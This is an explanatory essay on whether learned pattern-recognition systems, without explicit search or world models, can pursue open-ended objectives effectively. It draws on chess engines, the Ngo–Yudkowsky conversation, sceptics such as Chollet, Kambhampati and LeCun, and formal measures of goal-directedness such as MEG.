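# Can shallow pattern-recognition systems pursue open-ended objectives effectively?

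## What is a shallow pattern-recognition system, and what is an open-ended objective?

Pattern recognition means producing an output for an input by using regularities learned from examples. Most current AI systems do this at their core. A neural network receives a photograph, a board position or a stretch of text, and returns a label, a move or the next piece of a word. Pursuing an objective seems to be a different sort of activity. A person who wants to keep a shop in business thinks about what might happen, compares options and changes course when something goes wrong. Researchers in AI and AI safety disagree about whether a system needs these extra abilities, chiefly search through possible actions and a model of the world, or whether enough learned patterns can replace them. Part of the disagreement is about words, because "shallow" has at least three meanings and "objective" covers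 very different tasks.

### Policies and their training

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. A thermostat's policy can be written in one line. The policies in dispute are neural networks, which perform a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. One run of the network from input to output is called a forward pass, and it takes the same number of steps whatever the input. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined a chess network with 15 layers and about 95 million parameters. It uses the same 15 layers for an obvious recapture as for a complicated endgame. Many of the clearest examples in this field come from chess, because programs can play it well with or without search.

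Engineers train a policy by imitation, by reward, or by both in turn. In imitation, the network learns to copy a teacher. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, to evaluate every legal move in every position. At 50 milliseconds a move, the 15.3 billion evaluations took about 8,864 days of engine time. In behavioural cloning, the simplest of their set-ups, the network outputs a probability for each possible move, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce the penalty −log P(teacher's move | position). The penalty is 0.69 when the network assigns the teacher's move a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 when it assigns 0.9.

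Reinforcement learning trains a system by reward, without a teacher. The system acts and receives a score, and training makes actions that turned out better than expected more probable. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, applied this to a chess network that had already learned by imitation. The network played against itself, and they compared its estimates of its chances before and after each move. The difference determined how much training raised or lowered that move's probability.

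They added the reward stage for two reasons. First, the network's teacher was a program that searches, so its choices of moves are only a rough guide for a network that doesn't search. Second, when the network plays on its own, it makes mistakes and reaches positions that weren't in the teacher's games. This is distribution shift, a difference between the cases in training and the cases in use. However, reward training reinforces only the moves that the policy tries, so it can't recover a good move whose probability has fallen to zero.

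With either method, the network has a teacher or a reward only during training. Afterwards its parameters are fixed and hold a compressed approximation of the behaviour that training demonstrated or rewarded. The largest network of Ruoss and colleagues has 270 million parameters, about one for every 57 Stockfish evaluations in its training data. A table of stored answers would have been little use, because almost every game soon reaches a position that isn't in the data. Only 1.33% of the 10,000 test puzzles began from a position that also appeared in training. The network solved 95.4% of the puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish.

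### Direct and amortised optimisation

Stockfish arrives at its judgements by search, while the network that copies it does not search, at least not visibly. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post for the AI safety company Conjecture, Beren Millidge (2022) proposed terms for this difference. A system does direct optimisation when it works out a good action on the spot by comparing the consequences of alternatives. It does amortised optimisation when it learns, from many solved cases, a mapping that gives an answer to a new case without solving it afresh. The word "amortised" comes from accounting, and here it means that the large amount of computation used in training is spread over all later uses.

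Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, expresses the difference between direct and amortised optimisation in symbols. Let x be the situation, y a candidate action, and f(y; x) a measure of how bad y is in x. A direct optimiser searches from scratch for the y that minimises f each time it receives an x. An amortised optimiser has learned a function ŷ(x) whose output should be close to that best y, and in its pure form it no longer evaluates f. Training tunes ŷ for a particular distribution of situations, with no guarantee of good answers outside it. The learned function can be much faster than direct optimisation. In an example from training an image model, a batch of 1,024 such problems takes 8 seconds to solve directly and 0.4 milliseconds with the learned function, at the same quality.

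Sandmann and colleagues analyse a chess puzzle that illustrates both methods. Black has 38 legal moves. The right one is to move a knight to g3, which gives check but lets a pawn take the knight. If the pawn does, it opens the file in front of White's king, and Black can then checkmate by moving a rook to h6.

A direct optimiser builds a tree of possible moves. It lists the 38 moves, then White's replies to each, then Black's replies to those. Positions average about 30 legal moves, so an unguided program would face roughly 34,000 sequences (38 × 30 × 30), though fewer in practice because a check restricts the replies. At the end of each sequence, it tests for mate or estimates who stands better. It carries the results back up the tree, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself. The knight move scores highest because every reply to it leads to mate. Given the rules and enough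 time, the same procedure works on a position unlike any other.

The policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, takes the same board and, in one forward pass, returns a probability for each of the 38 moves. The knight move gets 87.5%, and the runner-up, a rook retreat, gets 1.35%. No part of the program sets up the board with the rook on h6. The network's answer relies on searches that Leela's developers ran earlier, on other positions, to produce training data.

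Most strong game programs are hybrids. Millidge's example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in which a learned policy suggests where to look, a learned value function estimates how good a position is so that the search can stop early, and a tree search does the comparing. Leela's full engine works in the same way. For each move it keeps the network's prior probability P, the number of visits so far N, and the average value Q of what it has found beyond that move, and at every step it follows the move with the highest

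Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

where c is a weight that grows slowly as the search goes on. A move with a high prior gets early attention, and keeps it only if Q holds up. A neglected move sees its second term rise as the total grows, so its turn may still come. In the puzzle the 87.5% prior steers the search to the knight move almost at once. During training the visit counts become the imitation target for the network, so the search teaches the policy while the policy guides the search.

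In the system described in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), the policy alone played at 1,658 Elo, and adding 100,000 searches per move raised this to 3,251. (Elo is the chess rating scale, on which a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91%.) *Chessformer* (2026) describes a single network that picks moves alone in some tests and guides Leela's search in others. Older engines relied much more on direct optimisation. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated positions using hand-written rules (*PAWN*, 2026). Stockfish still searches, but since 2020 it has relied on a small learned network to evaluate positions.

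Some systems fall in between. The best policy of Ruoss and colleagues, for example, runs the network once for every legal move and plays the move with the highest predicted value, so it already compares alternatives one move ahead.

### Three meanings of "shallow"

Calling a trained network shallow may mean that it takes few computation steps per decision. The number of steps matters, up to a point. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers in a small network while holding the number of parameters constant. The network solved 54.7% of a set of puzzles with 2 layers, 81.3% with 16, and 79.5% with 32, though it did worse with 4 layers than with 2. Steps are harder to count in language models, because they run one forward pass for each piece of a word and then read their own output back.

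The complaint may instead be that the network has learned surface regularities, patterns that hold in cases like the training data and fail in mildly different ones. Leela's policy network has a fault of this sort. Its last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in the rare position where winning requires giving up a piece. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles that the network gets wrong even though an earlier layer ranked the winning move first, and 87.3% of them involve a sacrifice. When they ran Leela's own training search on these positions, it put 93.1% of its visits on the right move. Training would therefore have taught the network the right answer if such positions had come up, but most likely they never did.

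A third complaint is that the system does not search and has no world model, meaning internal information it could use to predict the results of actions.

A system can be shallow in one of these ways and not in another. Leela's network, without the engine around it, takes few steps and builds no visible tree of moves. Yet in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy, on puzzles that it solves. That activity therefore contains some information about the future of the game. But they followed single lines of play and did not test whether the network compares several, so the finding does not show that it searches.

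An endgame table, which stores the correct move for every position with a handful of pieces, is shallow in one way but not another. It needs only one look-up and doesn't search or predict, but it is never wrong within its range, so it avoids the errors that come from relying on surface regularities. Deep Blue had the opposite combination. It searched on a huge scale and used the exact rules of chess as its world model, but it evaluated the position at the end of each line with rules of thumb that could misjudge unusual positions.

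It is unsettled how much search could fit inside a forward pass. Millidge thought that powerful search is hard to build inside a network with a fixed number of steps and no loops, though he was quite uncertain. One reader of the post replied that the space of such networks is very large and that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimiser requires.

### Kinds of objective, and what counts as effective

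Training fixes a chess network's objective. The teacher's labels or the reward set that objective as winning, and afterwards nobody can ask the same network to win quickly, or to lose. This caused a problem for Ruoss and colleagues, whose labels recorded the chance of winning. Every forced mate that Stockfish saw counted as 100%, so a mate in three moves scored the same as a mate in five. As a result, the policy could switch plans from one move to the next, and it sometimes drew games it was winning. They worked around this by using Stockfish whenever the top five moves all scored above 99%.

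Other objectives, such as going to a named place or fetching a named object, are drawn from a large family and given at run time. A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as part of its input, so one network can serve many goals. In Amos's notation, the goal becomes part of x, and training then has to cover combinations of situations and goals, a much larger space than situations alone. Asking the policy to go to a place that never came up in training tests whether it can handle new goals.

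An open-ended objective has no fixed list of steps and often no final state. Running a shop at a profit is an example. The shopkeeper has to choose stock, set prices and deal with suppliers, tomorrow's problems depend partly on today's decisions, and there is no final state like checkmate in chess. Amortised optimisation is hard to apply here because it needs a dataset of solutions, which Millidge names as its key challenge, and no engine exists that could label 15 billion shop decisions. Direct optimisation is also difficult, since planning works poorly when there are very many possible actions, outcomes are partly random and much of the situation is hidden. The wording of a task can change whether it is open-ended. For example, replacing "keep the shop profitable" with "sell this crate by Friday" gives the task an end.

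A system pursues an objective effectively if it gets better outcomes than a stated baseline and continues to do so when circumstances change, regardless of how it works. The baseline matters because the same system can seem much more effective against one baseline than another. In fast games on Lichess, the network built by Ruoss and colleagues was rated 2895 against humans and 2299 against other programs. To explain the gap, they suggest that humans resign lost positions while programs play on, that the two pools of players may not share a rating scale, and that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. Miłosz and colleagues decline to call such networks "grandmaster" because nobody has tested them at the slow time controls of serious tournaments.

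The measured outcome must also be the one stated in the objective. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of their network on puzzles alone, it made the largest tactical gains in their study but lost roughly 260 Elo in actual play. For the shop, a reasonable baseline would be a simple rule, such as reordering whatever sold last week, or a competent human manager. The measure would be profit over several months, and a sudden rise in a supplier's prices would be one of the changes the system must cope with.

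## Why might pattern recognition be too little, or enough, for pursuing goals?

Nobody can give an amortised system billions of labelled shop decisions to learn from, but it might still run a shop well if training on other tasks had taught it procedures general enough to carry over. In September 2021, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had a written conversation largely about whether machine learning produces such procedures. Yudkowsky expected advanced AI to be extremely hard to control, and Ngo was more optimistic. They disagreed partly about how closely understanding the world is tied to acting on it.

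### Shallow and deep patterns

Yudkowsky and Ngo both discussed GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before. Yudkowsky described it as an interaction between "tons and tons of memorized shallow patterns". He thought it lacked deep problem-solving patterns, meaning learned procedures general enough to work across tasks that look different on the surface. Ngo observed that GPT-3 could do a number of reasoning tasks while showing little agency, by which he roughly meant large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long periods. He took this as some evidence that a system could understand the world better than people do while being much less agentic.

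Yudkowsky replied that it is very hard to build a system that drives red cars well but is nowhere near being able to drive blue ones, because the patterns it learns for steering and braking have nothing to do with paint. He thought that proving theorems, chipping stone axes and manipulating people also have more in common than they seem to, so a system that learned one of them in a very general way would be close to the others. He added that people who don't know what two abilities share will predictably imagine them as more separable than they are. Ngo answered that ignorance also biases people in the opposite direction, since they tend to lump together abilities whose mechanisms they don't know. Yudkowsky agreed, giving the example of someone who knew nothing of eyes, ears and the brain areas behind them, and who would assume that anything able to see could also hear. General arguments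 about ignorance therefore don't settle much, and the answer depends on which abilities actually share mechanisms.

Their views were closest on mathematics. Yudkowsky thought that a shallow system might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture in number theory, though he wasn't sure it would work. The system would learn a huge stock of relatively shallow proof patterns through self-play, and an outer program like the one in AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, would direct the search. This design combines amortised and direct optimisation, and it suits formal proof because a computer can check every step. Science seemed harder to him because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and then look for an experiment that would distinguish between them, which is already planning.

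Ngo saw modelling the real world as a matter of degree. He thought mathematics relies much more on pattern recognition than running a company does, because a chief executive needs coherence over long periods, long-term memory, motivation and the ability to monitor their own thinking. Running the shop also requires these things.

AI systems have since made great progress in formal mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic then cut the machine-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The claim is extraordinary, and this account of it is second-hand. Even if the proof is correct, it doesn't settle the disagreement between Ngo and Yudkowsky, because both allowed that a system could be superb at formal proof and poor at acting in the world.

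### What a shallow system should get wrong

The conversation yielded two predictions that later evidence can check. One is that a system that has only memorised many shallow patterns should fail on an example mildly outside its training data. Yudkowsky proposed this test after Ngo suggested that a system might have only a shallow understanding of how to cause effects in the world and Yudkowsky asked what he meant by shallow. Ngo roughly accepted the test. Yudkowsky's illustration was a model that can work out 27 × 18 but not the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18 metres. He immediately conceded that Codex, OpenAI's programming model of that year, had shown those two problems to be very close together.

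A failure on the near-miss test is more informative than a success. A model that fails on a mild variation has a shallow pattern at that point, but one that succeeds may have seen the variation before, since nobody can search an internet-sized training set for every paraphrase. Chess gives cleaner evidence, though it is mixed. Ruoss and colleagues' network solves most puzzles it hasn't seen before, while Leela's policy network tends to make mistakes in positions involving sacrifices. A trained network can evidently have general patterns for one type of position and shallow ones for another, so calling a whole system "shallow" is too coarse.

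The other prediction is about coherence over time. Ngo imagined an agent trained to do scientific experiments lasting a few hours or days. It would be very good at finding patterns in the data over that span, but if it ran for a week or a month it would forget what it was doing, because long-term memory is a specific skill that its training hadn't required. Yudkowsky pointed to Transformer-XL, an earlier language model. As he remembered it, the model was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then worked on stretches of about 4,000. This tenfold extension didn't surprise Ngo, though a hundredfold one would have surprised him a little. Yudkowsky said that neither would surprise him.

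The gap between those two expectations is large in practice. For an agent trained on four-hour tasks, ten times the training length is one working week, and a hundred times is ten working weeks. However, text length is only a loose guide to task length.

Ngo's prediction was about an agent that never trained on long tasks. An agent that worked coherently for weeks would therefore be evidence against him only if it had trained solely on short tasks. Published measurements of how long agents can work don't usually distinguish agents that trained on long tasks from those that didn't, and the measurements are in dispute. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds fast progress that is becoming harder to measure, while *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that agents manage far shorter tasks in real research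 than benchmarks imply.

### Tables, maps and rules

Yudkowsky also argued that shallow patterns should be insufficient because reality is complicated, so even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour. He said that a rulebook with entries of the form "if you observe this, do that" would need an unmanageable number of rules to match a goal-seeking agent that models its surroundings and searches for actions.

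Imagine a robot on a 20 by 20 grid, with walls between some neighbouring cells. It can step north, south, east or west, and its goal is to reach a given cell. A table that lists the right step for every pair of position and goal has 400 × 400 = 160,000 entries. Each entry is one of four moves and takes two bits, so the table fits in 40 kilobytes.

If the goal is instead a list of three different cells that the robot must visit in order, there are 400 × 399 × 398 = 63,520,800 possible lists. With 400 positions for each, the table grows to about 25.4 billion entries, or 6 gigabytes. The table must also account for the robot's progress, because the right move from the same cell with the same list can depend on whether the robot has already reached the first target. This triples the table to about 76 billion entries. For lists of ten cells, the table would have about 4 × 10²⁸ entries even without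 accounting for progress.

A map with a route-finding rule hardly grows as the list of targets gets longer. The grid has 760 boundaries between neighbouring cells, so 760 bits, or 95 bytes, can record where the walls are. To find a route, the program writes 0 on the target cell, 1 on every cell one step away, 2 on the unmarked cells one step from those, and so on until it reaches the robot. At each step, the robot moves to a neighbour with a lower number. When it arrives, the program starts again with the next target, so the same few lines of code work for a list of three, ten or a hundred cells.

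There is also a solution between memorising everything and planning. The robot can keep the 40-kilobyte table for single goals and add a pointer to the current item on the list. It looks up the step for that item and moves the pointer on when it arrives. It never searches and has no map, yet it handles all 25 billion cases. Because there are so many cases, a policy that works across all the lists has to exploit structure they share, whether through a map, a formula or the reuse of smaller solutions. A million training examples would cover about 0.004% of the 25 billion entries, so a policy that did well on random new lists after such training could not be relying on recall.

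The pointer works only because the list fixes the order. Suppose the robot may visit the cells in any order and should take the shortest route. It then has to choose among 6 orders for three cells and more than 3.6 million for ten, and the single-goal table doesn't help it choose. A learned rule of thumb, such as going to the nearest remaining cell, may give a tolerable route. Finding the shortest one requires comparing alternatives, either during the task or beforehand.

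In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme lookup table. Programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that fits into a test of fixed length, say an hour. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins with all the lines typed so far and prints the next line. It would pass as an intelligent partner for that hour. Block argued that it has no intelligence at all, because any sense in its replies comes from the programmers.

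Yet the machine is perfectly effective without search or a world model, so look-up can in principle pursue a finite objective. The obstacles are the size of the table and the labour of filling it. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words there are 10³⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 words. If only one in 10²⁰⁰ made sense, that would still leave 10¹⁰⁰, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Somebody also has to work out all the replies in advance, so the thinking is done earlier but not reduced. An open-ended objective is harder still, because it continues after the hour is up and the machine has no entries for what comes next.

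### Would training find the general procedure?

These numbers don't guarantee that training will find the map and the rule, but Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect something like it. Some problems are difficult because they contain many subproblems, and an easy way to solve them all is to use patterns that overlap and fit together. He thought many search methods would find such patterns before they found a separate answer to each subproblem.

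On the grid, a network with a fixed number of parameters soon runs out of room for the table. Memorised answers need more capacity for each new type of goal, while a shared procedure needs it only once, so the procedure's advantage grows as goals are added. If this is right, enough training on varied tasks makes general procedures the easiest thing to learn. Ngo drew a parallel with biology, where genes have too little room to pass on what parents know, so each child has to work it out again. He thought people would cope less well with new tasks if genes could pass on more. Yudkowsky agreed about people, but suspected that gradient descent, which trains networks through small repeated adjustments, would not get as far as superintelligence with large models of GPT-3's type. He said he could be wrong.

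Training reduces errors on the training cases, so a short procedure has an advantage only if it also reduces those errors. Suppose that in 95% of the training cases no wall lies between the robot and its goal. A policy that heads straight for the goal is right in nearly all of them, and the few remaining cases do little to train it to take detours. The policy would also score 95% on tests drawn from the same mixture, which would hide the fault. Leela's trouble with sacrifices probably arose this way. Training on many different mazes addresses the problem directly, but only for the kinds of variety that the developers thought to include.

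A general procedure may also be hard for training to reach in small steps. Memorising a case reduces the error immediately, but a partial route-finder that numbers the cells without yet using the numbers to choose a move doesn't reduce it at all. Training can therefore reach another solution first, even when the general procedure is by far the shortest.

The fixed length of a forward pass is another obstacle, but a wide enough network could get around it. The numbering method needs one round for every step of the route, and a winding maze on this grid can require 399 steps, many more than Leela's network has layers. A faster method starts from all pairs of cells that are one step apart, joins them to get every route of up to two steps, then joins those to get every route of up to four. After nine doublings it covers every possible route, though the network must handle all 160,000 pairs of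 cells at once. A low number of layers therefore does not by itself rule out general route-finding.

### How far a learned function reaches

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge argued that a direct optimiser with enough computation can behave quite unlike it ever has before. An amortised system's behaviour outside its training distribution depends entirely on how well its function approximator, the trained network, generalises. He thought current networks almost certainly can't generalise accurately to cases arbitrarily far from their training data.

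He argued that more computation doesn't remove this limit. With unlimited computation, a direct optimiser finds the best solution, while an amortised one reaches the best possible estimate of the solutions in its data. His example was asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves the problem of aligning AI with human intentions. The training text includes no such book, only people's speculation about what one might contain, so a better imitator would produce more convincing speculation.

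The textbook example is persuasive for pure imitation but less so for training by reward. One commenter on the post pointed out that a developer with more computation for a reward-trained agent would mostly use it to gather more experience, so the data would grow with the computation. A policy can learn solutions this way that no human demonstrated. But it has to try them during training, which is easy in a game and much harder in a shop, where every experiment takes weeks and costs money.

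Other commenters disagreed about whether the distinction holds inside a network. One argued that language models do well at imitating goal-directed people, which suggests they do something close to search within the forward pass. Another replied that this doesn't follow, because a model trained at such scale may have learned rules of thumb that add up to goal-directed behaviour without ever searching.

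Yudkowsky had described cats in much the same way. When a cat fails to catch a mouse, small parts of its brain change, and later it looks up the changed patterns. These look-ups all favour catching mice because earlier failures and successes shaped them, even if no part of the cat is searching at that moment. He added that people do more explicit searching than cats, which is partly why they have spaceships. So behaviour that reliably leads to a goal is weak evidence of search, and researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it searches.

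Millidge's limit also applies more clearly to a single forward pass than to a whole system. One objection in the discussion of a later summary, *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, was that people are good at direct optimisation when they want to be, and that engineers could readily build artificial systems that are closer to direct optimisers than people are, even from learned parts. Millidge had allowed for this, since he regarded step-by-step prompting of language models as drawing out a very basic ability to plan.

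In the comments, Millidge also warned against expecting too much of long plans, because small prediction errors grow quickly and a plan made far in advance soon stops matching events. Practical control systems observe the result of each step and adjust. A policy that responds to each situation as it arises gets some of this benefit without planning. For the shopkeeper, checking the shelves every evening may be more useful than a detailed plan for the year. However, Millidge was recommending frequent replanning, and simply reordering whatever has run out doesn't help the shopkeeper decide whether to open a second shop.

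### Chollet, Kambhampati and LeCun

The best-known sceptics about language models each think a different ability is missing. François Chollet, who created the ARC series of reasoning tests, separates skill from generalisation. With enough training data, a developer can train a system to almost any level of skill at a known task, so that skill is little evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar one. A lookup table of 25 billion entries would perform very well on the grid it was built for, but would be useless if somebody moved a wall. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded, restates the idea by defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

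Chollet used to be pessimistic about language models. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by five to ten years, a remark quoted in Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (2026). By September 2026, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), he was saying that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and he had brought his AGI forecast forward.

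Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who works on planning, has described what language models do as approximate retrieval. A language model produces something that resembles the text it learned from, rather than returning an exact stored record as a database does. A plan produced this way can have the right form and still contain a step that is impossible at that moment, such as lifting a block with another block on top of it. Renaming the objects and actions in a task should make no difference to a model that works from the task's rules, so his group has tested models on planning benchmarks with disguised names. His claim is a version of the near-miss prediction. He still sees a role for language models in planning, where they would propose plans and a separate, reliable program would check them. This is close to the division of labour that Yudkowsky described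 for theorem proving.

Yann LeCun objects that almost none of the AI agents in use in April 2026 could predict the outcomes of their actions. In a lecture that month, reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he called acting without such predictions a bad method and possibly a dangerous one. He linked planning to a world model, which lets a system predict the results of several imagined actions and compare them before it acts. He wants systems to learn world models from video and other sensory data instead of mainly from text. In a talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he added that systems should be able to plan, possibly at several levels of detail, to fulfil an objective. LeCun has a commercial interest in this approach, as his company AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to build such systems.

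He has good reason to link world models to flexible goals. On the grid, a system with a map can take on a new kind of goal without retraining, and Jonathan Richens and colleagues have proved a related result for agents that achieve a wide enough range of goals. But a designer needn't build the model in as a separate part, and the system needn't learn it from video.

ARC-AGI-3, the newest ARC test, puts a system into unfamiliar turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal, so the system has to explore, work out both, and plan. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, turned the games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of the state and plan its moves. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median human tester. A language model therefore met LeCun's requirement, at least in these games, five months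 after his lecture.

Astra's results, however, came from a model that writes out reasoning before it acts, so they don't show that a bare forward pass is enough. On the standard set-up, in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects, its score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With software that also preserved its earlier reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9% at its best setting. In 2021 Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody could run GPT-3 at a greater search depth, as one can with MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a learned model. This was part of why he thought AGI was unlikely to look exactly like GPT-3. Language models now have a similar setting, and most of what the sceptics said about GPT-3 and its immediate successors concerned systems without it.

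How far this ability extends is less clear. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, has argued for years that AI needs symbolic world models. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepts that Astra builds them and says the key question is how robustly it can do so. He suspects that the model will do best where its answers can be checked and run into many problems on open-ended, real-world tasks. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a similar reservation from ARC Prize's organisers, that closed, deterministic puzzles don't capture the complexity of open-ended settings. In a deterministic game, a player who sees a lever open a door can count on it to work again, but a shopkeeper who cuts a price and sells more can't tell from one trial whether the price or the weather was responsible. By the time there is enough evidence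 to decide, a competitor may have changed the effect of the price cut.

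## What does it mean for a learned system to have a goal?

In Yudkowsky's example, a cat chases mice whether or not any part of its brain searches for a way to catch them. Whether the cat has a goal depends on the definition. Some researchers say a system has a goal if an observer can predict its actions by assuming it has one. Others require the system to search through possible actions, or look at how it would respond if its actions had different effects.

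We can compare these definitions using three simple systems. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is colder than its setting and off when it is warmer. A chess planner, such as Stockfish, works through possible moves and replies and picks the move with the best result. The third system is a table that stores the planner's choice for every position that could come up. It would play exactly as well as the planner without searching. Nobody could build such a table for the whole game, but smaller ones exist for endgames.

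### Goals as a way to predict behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that observers attribute goals to a system to predict its behavior. An observer who does this takes what he called the intentional stance, treating the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and expecting it to do whatever serves those desires. The physical stance instead bases predictions on the laws of physics and what the system is made of. The intentional stance is justified when it predicts well, whether or not the observer finds anything inside the system that corresponds to a desire.

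The intentional stance adds nothing when applied to a falling stone. Newton's laws explain why the stone follows a parabola, and assuming that it wants to reach the ground does not. In practice, nobody could use the physical stance to predict the chess planner's moves by tracking the currents in a processor. But anyone who knows some chess can predict that the planner will usually take an undefended queen, and the same prediction works for the table.

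Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between the two stances into a calculation. They compared two families of explanation for a system's behaviour. A "device" explanation is a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, while an "agent" explanation names a goal and derives the actions from it. If both families start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

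where A is the probability that the agent explanations, taken together, gave to the observed actions, and D is the same figure for the device explanations. Within each family, explanations that the observer found more plausible beforehand carry more weight.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the agent explanations, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. Under the device explanations, each step depended only on the previous step and on what was directly in front, which still allows about 280 trillion rules. The method classed a triangle that ran in circles as a device, and one that went straight to the magenta balloon as an agent, at odds of roughly 940 to 1. It also classed a triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because a simple reactive rule would rarely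 have reached it. When the triangle changed targets halfway, the method favoured the agent explanation only after they had allowed for changes of goal.

Whether a system counts as having a goal therefore depends on how simply it can be described as a mechanism instead. For a thermostat, the rule "if it is colder than the setting, heat" is about as short as the goal "keep the room near the setting", so Orseau and colleagues regard it as a borderline case. A lookup table of chess moves is much longer than the goal of winning, which favours the agent explanation. They make this point about AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go at a high level without search. Described as a mechanism, the network is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, so it is much easier to describe as something that wants to win.

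This advantage shrinks if any computer program can count as a device explanation. A short program that searches for a good move and prints it also maps inputs to outputs, so a device explanation never has to be much longer than the goal plus the search program. Penalizing explanations for computing time would help, but Orseau and colleagues warn that this could make almost everything look like an agent unless goals are penalized too. They call the resulting probability subjective because it depends on what the observer knows and assumes.

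### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure a degree instead of choosing between two categories. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the amount by which assuming a goal improves predictions of a system's actions, compared with guessing at random. The goal takes the form of a utility function U, which gives every outcome a number. For a policy π,

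MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

Here D is a decision, and the sum runs over all the system's decisions. Pa_D is the information available at that decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows its actual policy. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat.

Each π* is a model of how something pursuing U might behave. It has maximum entropy, meaning that it is as random as it can be while still achieving a given average utility. There are models for every achievable level, from the worst to the best, so a clumsy system can still count as goal-directed. The formula uses whichever model predicts the system best. For a single decision, the models have the form

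π*(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

where s is the situation, d is one of the options, d′ runs over all of them, and β is the strength with which utility guides the choice. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best option becomes almost certain.

Suppose that an agent has two buttons and presses the rewarded one 90% of the time. The rewarded button has utility +1 and the other −1. Random guessing gives every press a probability of 0.5, and log 0.5 = −0.693. A model that expects the rewarded button 70% of the time has an average log probability of 0.9 · log 0.7 + 0.1 · log 0.3 = −0.441, an improvement of 0.25. A model that expects it 99% of the time improves on guessing by only 0.22, because the occasional wrong press counts heavily against it. The best model expects 90%, which corresponds to β = log 3. Its average log probability is −0.325, so

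MEG = 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats,

which is log 2 minus the entropy of a 90/10 split. By the same method, MacDermott and colleagues find 0.19 for a mouse that heads towards its cheese 80% of the time and 0.69 for one that always does.

Doubling the utilities doesn't change the MEG score, because the best β halves. An agent that always presses the wrong button also scores 0.69, because its best β is negative. This is deliberate, since MEG measures how unlikely the system's results are to be accidental, and always losing is as unlikely to happen by accident as always winning. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could instead give such policies a negative score.

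Scores from different environments are not comparable. A thermostat that checks the room once a minute, with one right action each time, scores 0.69 nats per check, or about 998 nats a day. A flawless 40-move game of chess with 30 legal moves at each turn scores at most 136 nats. In the puzzle with 38 legal moves, Leela's policy network gives the winning move a probability of 87.5%. If the goal is to find that move and all the others are equally bad, the network scores 2.8 nats, compared with 3.6 for a planner that always finds it.

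MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a small grid world where wind can blow the agent off a cliff. A policy that acted at random 10% of the time scored 2.4 nats, and one that did so half the time scored 0.2. They also made the task easier by adding goal squares. The optimal policy's score fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 16.8 with three, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of aiming at it, but rose slightly to 18.9 with four.

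MEG can also measure goal-directedness when the goal is unknown. The tester names the variables that the system might be trying to influence, and an algorithm looks for the utility function over them that best predicts the system's behaviour. The result depends heavily on which variables the tester chooses. Any policy that always acts the same way in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little.

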